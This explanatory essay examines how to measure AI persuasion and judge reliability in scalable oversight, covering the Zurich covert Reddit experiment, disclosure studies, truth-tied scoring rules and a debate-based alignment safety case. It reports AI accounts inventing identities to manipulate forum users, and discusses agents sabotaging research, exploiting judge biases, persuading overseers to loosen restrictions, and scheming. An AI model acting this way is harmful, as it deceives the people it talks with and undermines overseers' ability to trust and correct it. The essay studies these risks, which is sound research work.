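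People may not need to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. Several skeptics in the study considered a 1% risk very high. One thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%. Karger suggests that researchers might find more agreement by asking the two groups about particular policies, such as making AI developers liable for harm. An argument that left a skeptic's credence at 1% could still succeed if it persuaded her to support such a policy.

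### An audience that moved

The same debate looks very different with an audience of newcomers. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin asked questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

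The rise in the median overstates the change. The median moved up by one of the survey's answer ranges, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The people who moved most were those who had heard least about the subject beforehand.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
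| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference appeared during the event. Newcomers may have changed their estimates because the arguments were new to them, as reasonable judges would. They may also have known fewer objections. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts gained more from the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, too few to show that experts in general would become less worried.

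The audience was also unusual from the start, since its members had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When other researchers asked 1,321 AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. The Harvard survey asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised the estimates, but the difference is so large that who attended must explain much of it.

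## Consent of the person being persuaded

The audience at the Harvard event knew from the title of the book what the speaker wanted them to believe. Other judges know much less. A judge might agree to any of four things without agreeing to the rest:

- hearing arguments about a question
- being the target of an attempt to change her mind
- hearing claims that may be false
- letting the speaker use her personal details to tailor the case

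A judge in a debate experiment usually knows that one speaker may be defending a wrong answer, so she has accepted the first three. She could still object if the debaters had searched her old forum posts to find out what frightens her.

### Manipulation as trickery

Philosophers disagree about what makes persuasion manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several competing accounts. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which one person tries to make another's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. On this account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he fills him with false beliefs and unfounded jealousy.

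On this account, trying to change someone's mind is not manipulative as long as the speaker offers what they consider good reasons. A speaker manipulates a judge by telling her something the speaker believes is false, or by listing only the favourable facts to distract her from more important ones. Tailoring an argument to the judge may help her understand it, as when a speaker chooses a medical example for a nurse. But using a recently bereaved judge's grief to make a weak argument feel urgent is manipulative.

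Noggle judges speakers by their own standards, so on his account someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers ask whether the reasons a speaker gives are actually bad. Their test is easier to apply to an AI system, because a fact-checker can often find out whether a model's claims are true, but finding out what the model believes is much harder.

The main objection to the trickery account is that it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which can work without deceiving anyone. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition also leaves out nagging, but under it a secret attempt to influence someone counts as manipulation even if every claim is true. On Noggle's account, secrecy is manipulative only if the speaker uses it to create a false impression, such as that the speaker is neutral or human.

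### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, an experiment they describe in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. AI models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. For personalised replies, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

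The researchers counted a reply as a success if it earned a delta, the forum's sign that a poster's view has changed.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI models that saw only the post | 17% (12–23%) |
| AI models that also had the guesses about the poster | 18% (13–25%) |
| An AI model trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human users | 3% (2–3%) |

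The AI's advantage is large, but each of its replies was selected from 16 candidates before anyone saw it, while the human figure includes careless replies. The results also cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped those that later disappeared. Profiling the posters, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference to persuasion.

The AI also invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity for the writer. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study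 after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

The invented stories create a measurement problem as well as an ethical one. A survivor's experience is evidence, so a poster who changes her view because of it may be reasoning well from fake testimony. The write-up doesn't separate replies with invented identities from the rest, so the deltas can't measure how persuasive the arguments were on their own.

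By posting on r/ChangeMyView, people had agreed to let others argue with them and try to change their minds, but not to fabricated testimony or profiling. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments, so posters had reason to think they were talking to people.

### The researchers' defence and the response

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but thought the subject important enough to justify it. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the posters had asked for opposing arguments, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content. In their write-up,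 they add that many earlier studies used paid participants who knew they were being observed. This matters because a propagandist wouldn't warn the targets, so an experiment that does may misjudge the danger.

The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they wrote that it was "not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show whether a real poster would change their mind after reading the AI's reply. The moderators also said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, an argument that doesn't depend on having an equally good alternative.

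Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the whole forum, because members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in good faith. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that research participants provide a service and so must know about the risks, even low ones.

One commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggested a compromise based on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok. People can approve a type of secret in advance without knowing the details, as citizens do with war plans. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some undisclosed experiments. The commenter expected the forum to refuse, but said this did not excuse the researchers from asking.

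The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. It later promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

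Reddit suspended the accounts, removed their comments and made formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised for the distress they caused, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. Copies of their write-up are still available.

### What disclosure does to the score

Telling a judge that someone is trying to persuade her can change the result. She may resist, or she may report a bigger change of mind than she feels because she thinks the experimenter wants one. If she isn't told, she behaves more naturally but hasn't consented.

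In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured the effect of disclosure by having 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. All participants knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group was told nothing more, a second saw a prominent label for AI-generated content, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions.

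Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of each group, including those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more in their own minds, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot.

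Because the instructions included an order to hide the goal, people may have reacted more to the attempted concealment than to the persuasion. A speaker who announced the same goal might lose less influence. Some people, having read the chatbot's instructions for persuading them, may also have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their views.

The group that saw the instructions may have judged the arguments better, despite its smaller score, because a rational judge who learns that a speaker chose facts to support one side should allow for the facts left out. Or the group may have become suspicious of everything, including good evidence. To tell which happened, an experimenter would have to disclose the speaker's intent on questions with known answers and check whether judges resisted false conclusions more than true ones. The answer would be useful to AI developers, because the people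 supervising a system may not know that its training rewarded it for winning their approval.

Telling people only that the speaker is an AI has small or mixed effects. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages moved views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Stanford Graduate School of Business) reports experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought an AI had written it.

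### Eight weeks of covert argument

Secrecy also puts the persuader at a disadvantage, because they have to wait for a natural opportunity to raise the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

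Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. However, the covert chatbot argued only when the user happened to raise the topic, while the open conversation was devoted to it, so the difference doesn't show that people are more easily persuaded when they know about the attempt.

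The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, make the related criticism that most research measures attitude change under forced exposure and ignores whether people consider the persuasion legitimate. Someone who can refuse the conversation may never hear the argument that would have changed their mind. A score from people who had to listen therefore measures the argument's effect on those who hear it, but it can't be used to predict how many people would choose to listen.

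### Participants, prize judges and collaborators

Paid participants normally agree to take part in a study, but experimenters can withhold its purpose, the speaker's identity or the fact that some claims are false. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied chatbots with hidden incentives and treated the concealment as "authorized deception", a term ethicists use when participants agree beforehand that a study may mislead them in some way. Participants consented to the procedures and were told the incentive and the study's purpose at the end. The researchers excluded extreme or illegal harms. This comes close to the commenter's suggestion for r/ChangeMyView, though people who know that a study may deceive them are probably more suspicious than ordinary users.

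The sponsor of an essay prize has agreed to much more. By publishing its credences, the Future Fund invited strangers to try to change its mind and gave them the information they needed to tailor their arguments. It also controlled the money and could stop reading at any time. But it hadn't invited fabricated evidence, and an entrant who invented a forecast to push the Fund's credence past a threshold would have deceived it, just as the Zurich accounts deceived posters.

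Partners in an adversarial collaboration agree to try to persuade each other. Each tells the other what would change their mind, responds to the other's arguments, and helps decide what counts as evidence. This is the fullest consent of the three, but it requires people willing to spend weeks with an opponent, and they often have a public position to defend. Paid strangers have less at stake in the answer, but they also have less say in the study and may need the money enough to tolerate a conversation they dislike.

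### Whether debriefing undoes the change

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the experimenters hid from them. An experimenter can't rely on the effect of persuasion disappearing by itself. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the change in participants' views caused by a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

There is little direct evidence that debriefing returns people to their earlier beliefs. The closest test is the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which a second, corrective conversation more than undid the persuasion. But that conversation rebutted the claims in detail, whereas a notice that the speaker had a hidden motive gives people a reason to distrust the speaker without telling them which claims were wrong.

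Restoring the judge's prior credence may also be the wrong aim. Suppose an argument raises her credence from 40% to 65%, and the experimenter then reveals that one of its statistics was invented. If the remaining evidence is sound and supports 50%, she should end at 50%. A good debriefing would identify the false claims and let her reconsider. The experimenter would have to ask for her credence a third time to find out whether the debriefing worked.

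The Zurich posters learned of the experiment from a public announcement, up to five months after reading the replies, and anyone who had left the forum by then could easily have missed it. Other users who had read the AI's comments without replying could easily have missed it too, and the deltas did not count their changes of mind.

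## Ways to tie belief change to truth

A judge can consent to every part of an experiment and still be persuaded of something false by a good argument. A belief-change score counts that as a success. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the score also depend on truth, and each requires something extra, such as an answer key or an event that people can eventually observe.

### The same speaker on both sides

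Suppose judges start at 50% on a set of questions with known answers. They move 30 points towards the true answer when a speaker argues for it, and 25 points towards the false answer when the same speaker argues for that on the same questions. The speaker's persuasiveness is the average, 27.5 points, and the advantage of truth is the difference, 5 points. Another speaker might move judges 14 points when arguing for the true answer and 2 points when arguing for the false one. That speaker is less persuasive, at 8 points, but the advantage of truth is larger, at 12 points.

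The subtraction removes the effect of anything that helps a speaker equally on both sides, such as fluency or a confident tone. The two sides need separate judges, because hearing the case for one answer affects how a person judges the case for the other.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use the same idea to compare whole protocols. Their agent score difference is

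ASD = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

where p₁ is the judge's credence in the true answer after the speaker argues for it, and p₂ is the judge's credence in the false answer after the speaker argues for that. The two credences come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 100%. If they are 80% and 60%, the ASD is 0.29. In the first example above they are 80% and 75%, so it is only 0.06. At zero, a speaker rewarded with the judge's credence gains as much by lying as by telling the truth.

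The researchers prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy. In their example, the speaker picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the ASD would be zero, and nothing in the protocol would discourage a later model from lying.

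A test of the measure used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as speakers. The version tested is based on squared errors and runs from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no opponent | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge could already solve many of the problems, so debate added less than 0.2 to what the judge achieved alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, although the main difference was that the judge could ask the consultant questions. The researchers suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed, because the researchers told consultants to answer "with the sole goal of convincing" the judge but told the single-argument speakers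 to expect an opponent.

In these experiments the models lie because the researchers tell them to, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better. Lying may also be rewarded on a few questions even if it isn't on average, so the researchers suggest looking at the worst cases too. Without an answer key, nobody knows which of the judge's two changes in belief to subtract from the other, so arguing both sides shows only how far the judge follows whoever is speaking. That is still useful, because a judge who ends at 80% after the case for a claim and at 25% after the case against it shouldn't rely on a single speaker.

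### Answers that only experts know

An evaluator can get an answer key for difficult questions by choosing ones that experts can answer and the judge can't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, built a research programme around this design, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. They call it sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between the non-expert judge's and the experts'.

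The non-experts use the model to do a task they couldn't do alone, and try to reach justified confidence in the result. The researchers check the result against the experts' answers, then revise the method and repeat the experiment. In the first trial, people consulted a language model on two sets of hard questions, and the method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who can describe the software they want but can't check the code.

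Sandwiching catches wrong arguments that persuade non-experts, as Zhou's hidden answer key did with the model that learned to fool itself. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to bring sandwiching closer to real alignment research. One is to use research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. The other is to have one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. The hidden errors provide an answer key for real alignment research, but this key covers only errors that somebody knew how to plant.

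It is harder to tell whether a good result carries over to questions nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn to predict a poor measure. Researchers can't measure how well the agent designs experiments, because they have no way to evaluate whether an experiment reveals honesty.

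An evaluator can still gather indirect evidence by measuring the advantage of truth in several subjects. Consistent results, such as 5, 6 and 4 points in physics, history and law, would give more reason to expect a positive figure in other subjects than results of 15, 2 and −6. But the evaluator can only use subjects where someone has already found the answers, and judges may do worse on questions where the evidence hasn't yet been good enough for anyone to find the answer.

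### Explanations that improve forecasts

Some questions about AI will have an answer in a year or two, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by 2028. Tetlock and colleagues propose tournaments in which teams earn credit for explanations that make the other team's forecasts more accurate. Let p be a reader's credence before reading an explanation and q the credence afterwards, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation's score is the average, over all readers, of

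(p − y)² − (q − y)²

The proposal rewards explanations for moving readers toward the truth, not just for persuading them. If a reader's probability for an event rises from 40% to 65%, the explanation scores 0.24 if the event happens and −0.26 if it doesn't.

The rule also removes the incentive to leave out inconvenient facts. If the speaker thinks the event has probability r, the expected score is (p − r)² − (q − r)², which is highest when the judge ends at r. Take the judge who starts at 10%, and would move to 40% on hearing one fact but only to 20% on hearing two. A speaker rewarded for moving the judge reveals only the first fact. Under this rule, a speaker who knows both facts, and so believes 20%, has an expected score of −0.03 for revealing only the first and 0.01 for revealing both.

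That gain is small compared with the effect of luck. The honest speaker loses 0.03 for raising the reader's credence if the event doesn't happen, which is four times in five, and gains 0.17 if it does. An evaluator therefore needs many questions to tell good explanations from lucky ones. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can be right while holding a bad theory, so even a consistently useful explanation may give the wrong reasons.

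### Predicting another group's forecast

We can't wait until 2100 to score an explanation about human extinction. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting forecasters with good records into two separate groups and paying each forecaster for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to study the question and answer honestly, each forecaster's best prediction of that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

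Other expectations can also be self-sustaining. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They might agree on zero without any effort, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Only 500 million wins the prize if one of them always does the serious modelling, the others know this, and they expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same number.

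A forecaster who has found an obscure but important fact has a reason to ignore it, because the other group may not know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on different teams could agree on a number, so the organisers should keep membership anonymous. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expresses doubt that anonymity would stop a dedicated cheater.

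Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, a second for forecasts close to those of a superforecaster panel, and a third by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On another measure, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

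The target panel in that experiment had a proven record on similar questions, but no panel has such a record on extinction. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, and largely agreed. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the teams' ranking of the policies was roughly consistent with a leading study, but even a close match wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters might simply have found that study and reported its results. Tetlock and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

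This weakness matters most for new arguments. Suppose an evaluator uses the formula above with the panel's forecast in place of y. If the panel says 5%, and a sound argument that its members haven't considered moves a reader from 5% to 20%, the argument receives a score of −0.0225. The evaluator could let the panel read the argument first, but then the score depends on whether the argument persuades the panel, and the evaluator again needs to know whether the panel's changes of mind move it closer to the truth.

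### Saying in advance what would count

Before she reads anything, a judge can also write down what would change her mind. Suppose she gives a monitoring method a 40% chance of working. She writes that she would move to 70% if it caught a model that an independent group had trained to evade it, and to 30% if it failed. For these numbers to be consistent, she must give the method a 25% chance of catching the model, since 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

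She then reads an essay that reports no such test and ends at 65%. Her statement shows that something she hadn't named moved her, which may have been the writer's style or a good point she had overlooked. Like the movement test for coherent judges, this check needs no answer key, and it makes inventing a respectable reason afterwards harder for her. But it can't separate style from a point she failed to foresee, and many of the best arguments are ones the judge didn't foresee. She may also commit to poor evidence, such as a perfect score on honesty tests that a dishonest model would pass too. A speaker who sees her statement can tailor an argument to it, so the evaluator should keep it sealed until she has given her verdict.

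Tetlock and colleagues extend the idea to groups with conditional trees, in which forecasters name near-term events and say how probable a distant outcome would be if each event did or didn't happen. They rate an event by its evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = |average forecast if it happens − average forecast if it doesn't| ÷ (average spread of the forecasts within each case + a small constant)

Suppose forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average if an event happens and at 5% if it doesn't. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 points in each case, the ratio of the gap between the averages to the spread of forecasts is about 3. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the ratio is about 1. The result of a baseball championship scores about zero because it wouldn't change the forecasts. The formula ignores how likely the event is, although Tetlock and colleagues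 advise forecasters to avoid events that are informative but almost impossible. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the method by asking experts to build trees about AI risk. A high ratio shows that forecasters largely agree on how an event would change their forecasts, but they could all be misreading the event.

### What a safety claim needs from the judge

A developer might want to argue that a system is safe because a judge's verdicts trained it to be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would have to establish. A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre. It works on a question for about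 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example with false results. The developer must defend four claims:

1. Debate training has brought the agent close to its best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
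4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The judge's reliability matters most for the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with the result of an imaginary full debate, which follows every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each endpoint. The developer must show that real debates reach nearly the same answers as the full debate, and that the full debate finds the truth.

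The full debate can find the truth only if the judges' systematic errors are limited, though random errors should average out over training. An AI model that imitates human judges would give the verdicts, so the developer must also show that the imitation has no large biases. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence about the human judges. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with the right answers, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. No one knows how low the error rate has to be. Liu and colleagues ran roughly this kind of trial with detective-story debates, and their judges did little better than guessing.

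The fourth claim depends on how much harm the remaining errors could do. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and errs in 1% of them, the developer should expect about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent would choose those actions to do as much damage as possible, because nobody can say where the judge's errors lie. The developer must show that sabotage would take more than ten bad actions. The finished paper also has to survive several debates, but a false paper that exploits a bias shared by every judge may survive them all.

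### Better protocols, same judge

Theorists have made more progress on showing that a real debate can match the full one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice divides her claim into subclaims. Bob can then dispute a subclaim or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of 99 papers support her, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she relies on must then be wrong or misdescribed, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of finding one if he picks at random. If the debate has three such levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate. About 290 debates would catch her with 99% probability, while the full tree has about 970,000 endpoints. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol has a guarantee for each individual question,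 and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The guarantee takes the human judge's answers as given. If she is wrong about the last subclaim, the debaters reach the wrong answer, even if they do so more efficiently. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses the judge only as a black box that answers questions. They conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption.

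Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Irving would let Bob overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument holds up no matter which such set Bob chooses.

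The judge's error rate depends on which questions one counts. Irving notes that a low error rate on the questions people ordinarily face would not be enough for safety, because trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong.

The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no answer key. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. When they couldn't, a developer could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This second method finds the most protection the system can have while still making useful progress, which may be less than is needed to guard against the judge's errors.

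A second objection, illustrated with computer programs, is that Bob's allowance might cover an entire subject. If questions about AI deception make up 0.5% of all questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule every verdict about deception, and Alice then loses even when her argument is sound.

### Objections to the safety case

Buhl and colleagues judge that their own argument "is not strong with current techniques". In the comments on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one reader expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war" over the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. A co-author was also unsure, but thought honesty had a better chance in recursive debate, where a debater can lose over a single inconsistency that a speaker in an ordinary debate could bury among many other claims. The co-author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part,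 partly because the agent might persuade people to relax its restrictions.

Another reader asked whether the full debate would find the truth even with a reasonable judge, since some correct answers rest on hunches that are hard to defend step by step. The reader also doubted that developers could rule out an agent holding back good arguments during training unless they first solved most of the alignment problem. Buhl and colleagues list both difficulties as open.

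A third worry was that debaters would lead judges into questions so unfamiliar that the judges would answer in confusion, or need years of philosophical reflection to answer well. Irving hoped that a protocol could recognise such questions and decline to answer them. The reader replied that people struggle to give up wrong philosophical ideas they have accepted, and that nobody can formally define where philosophical theories are reliable. Irving answered that people can have some sense of a theory's limits before they have a better theory, as physicists did when they saw Newton's laws begin to fail long before they had relativity. Irving accepted that declining to answer would limit what the system could do, which would be dangerous if developers were competing with others who imposed no such limit.

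*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers tend to write safety cases to justify systems that already exist, whereas in established safety engineering a safety case guides a system's design and use throughout its life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies how developers should train and confine a system before they rely on it.

A judge who assesses every piece of evidence correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the pieces badly. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the safety case, imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a system isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge starts out 50% confident that the system isn't scheming, and that each paper doubles her odds. If the papers are independent, her confidence rises to 99.9%.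 But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that they are worthless if it is. Her confidence should then be 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 90%. That leaves about a 10% chance of scheming, a hundred times what she would get by treating the papers as independent.
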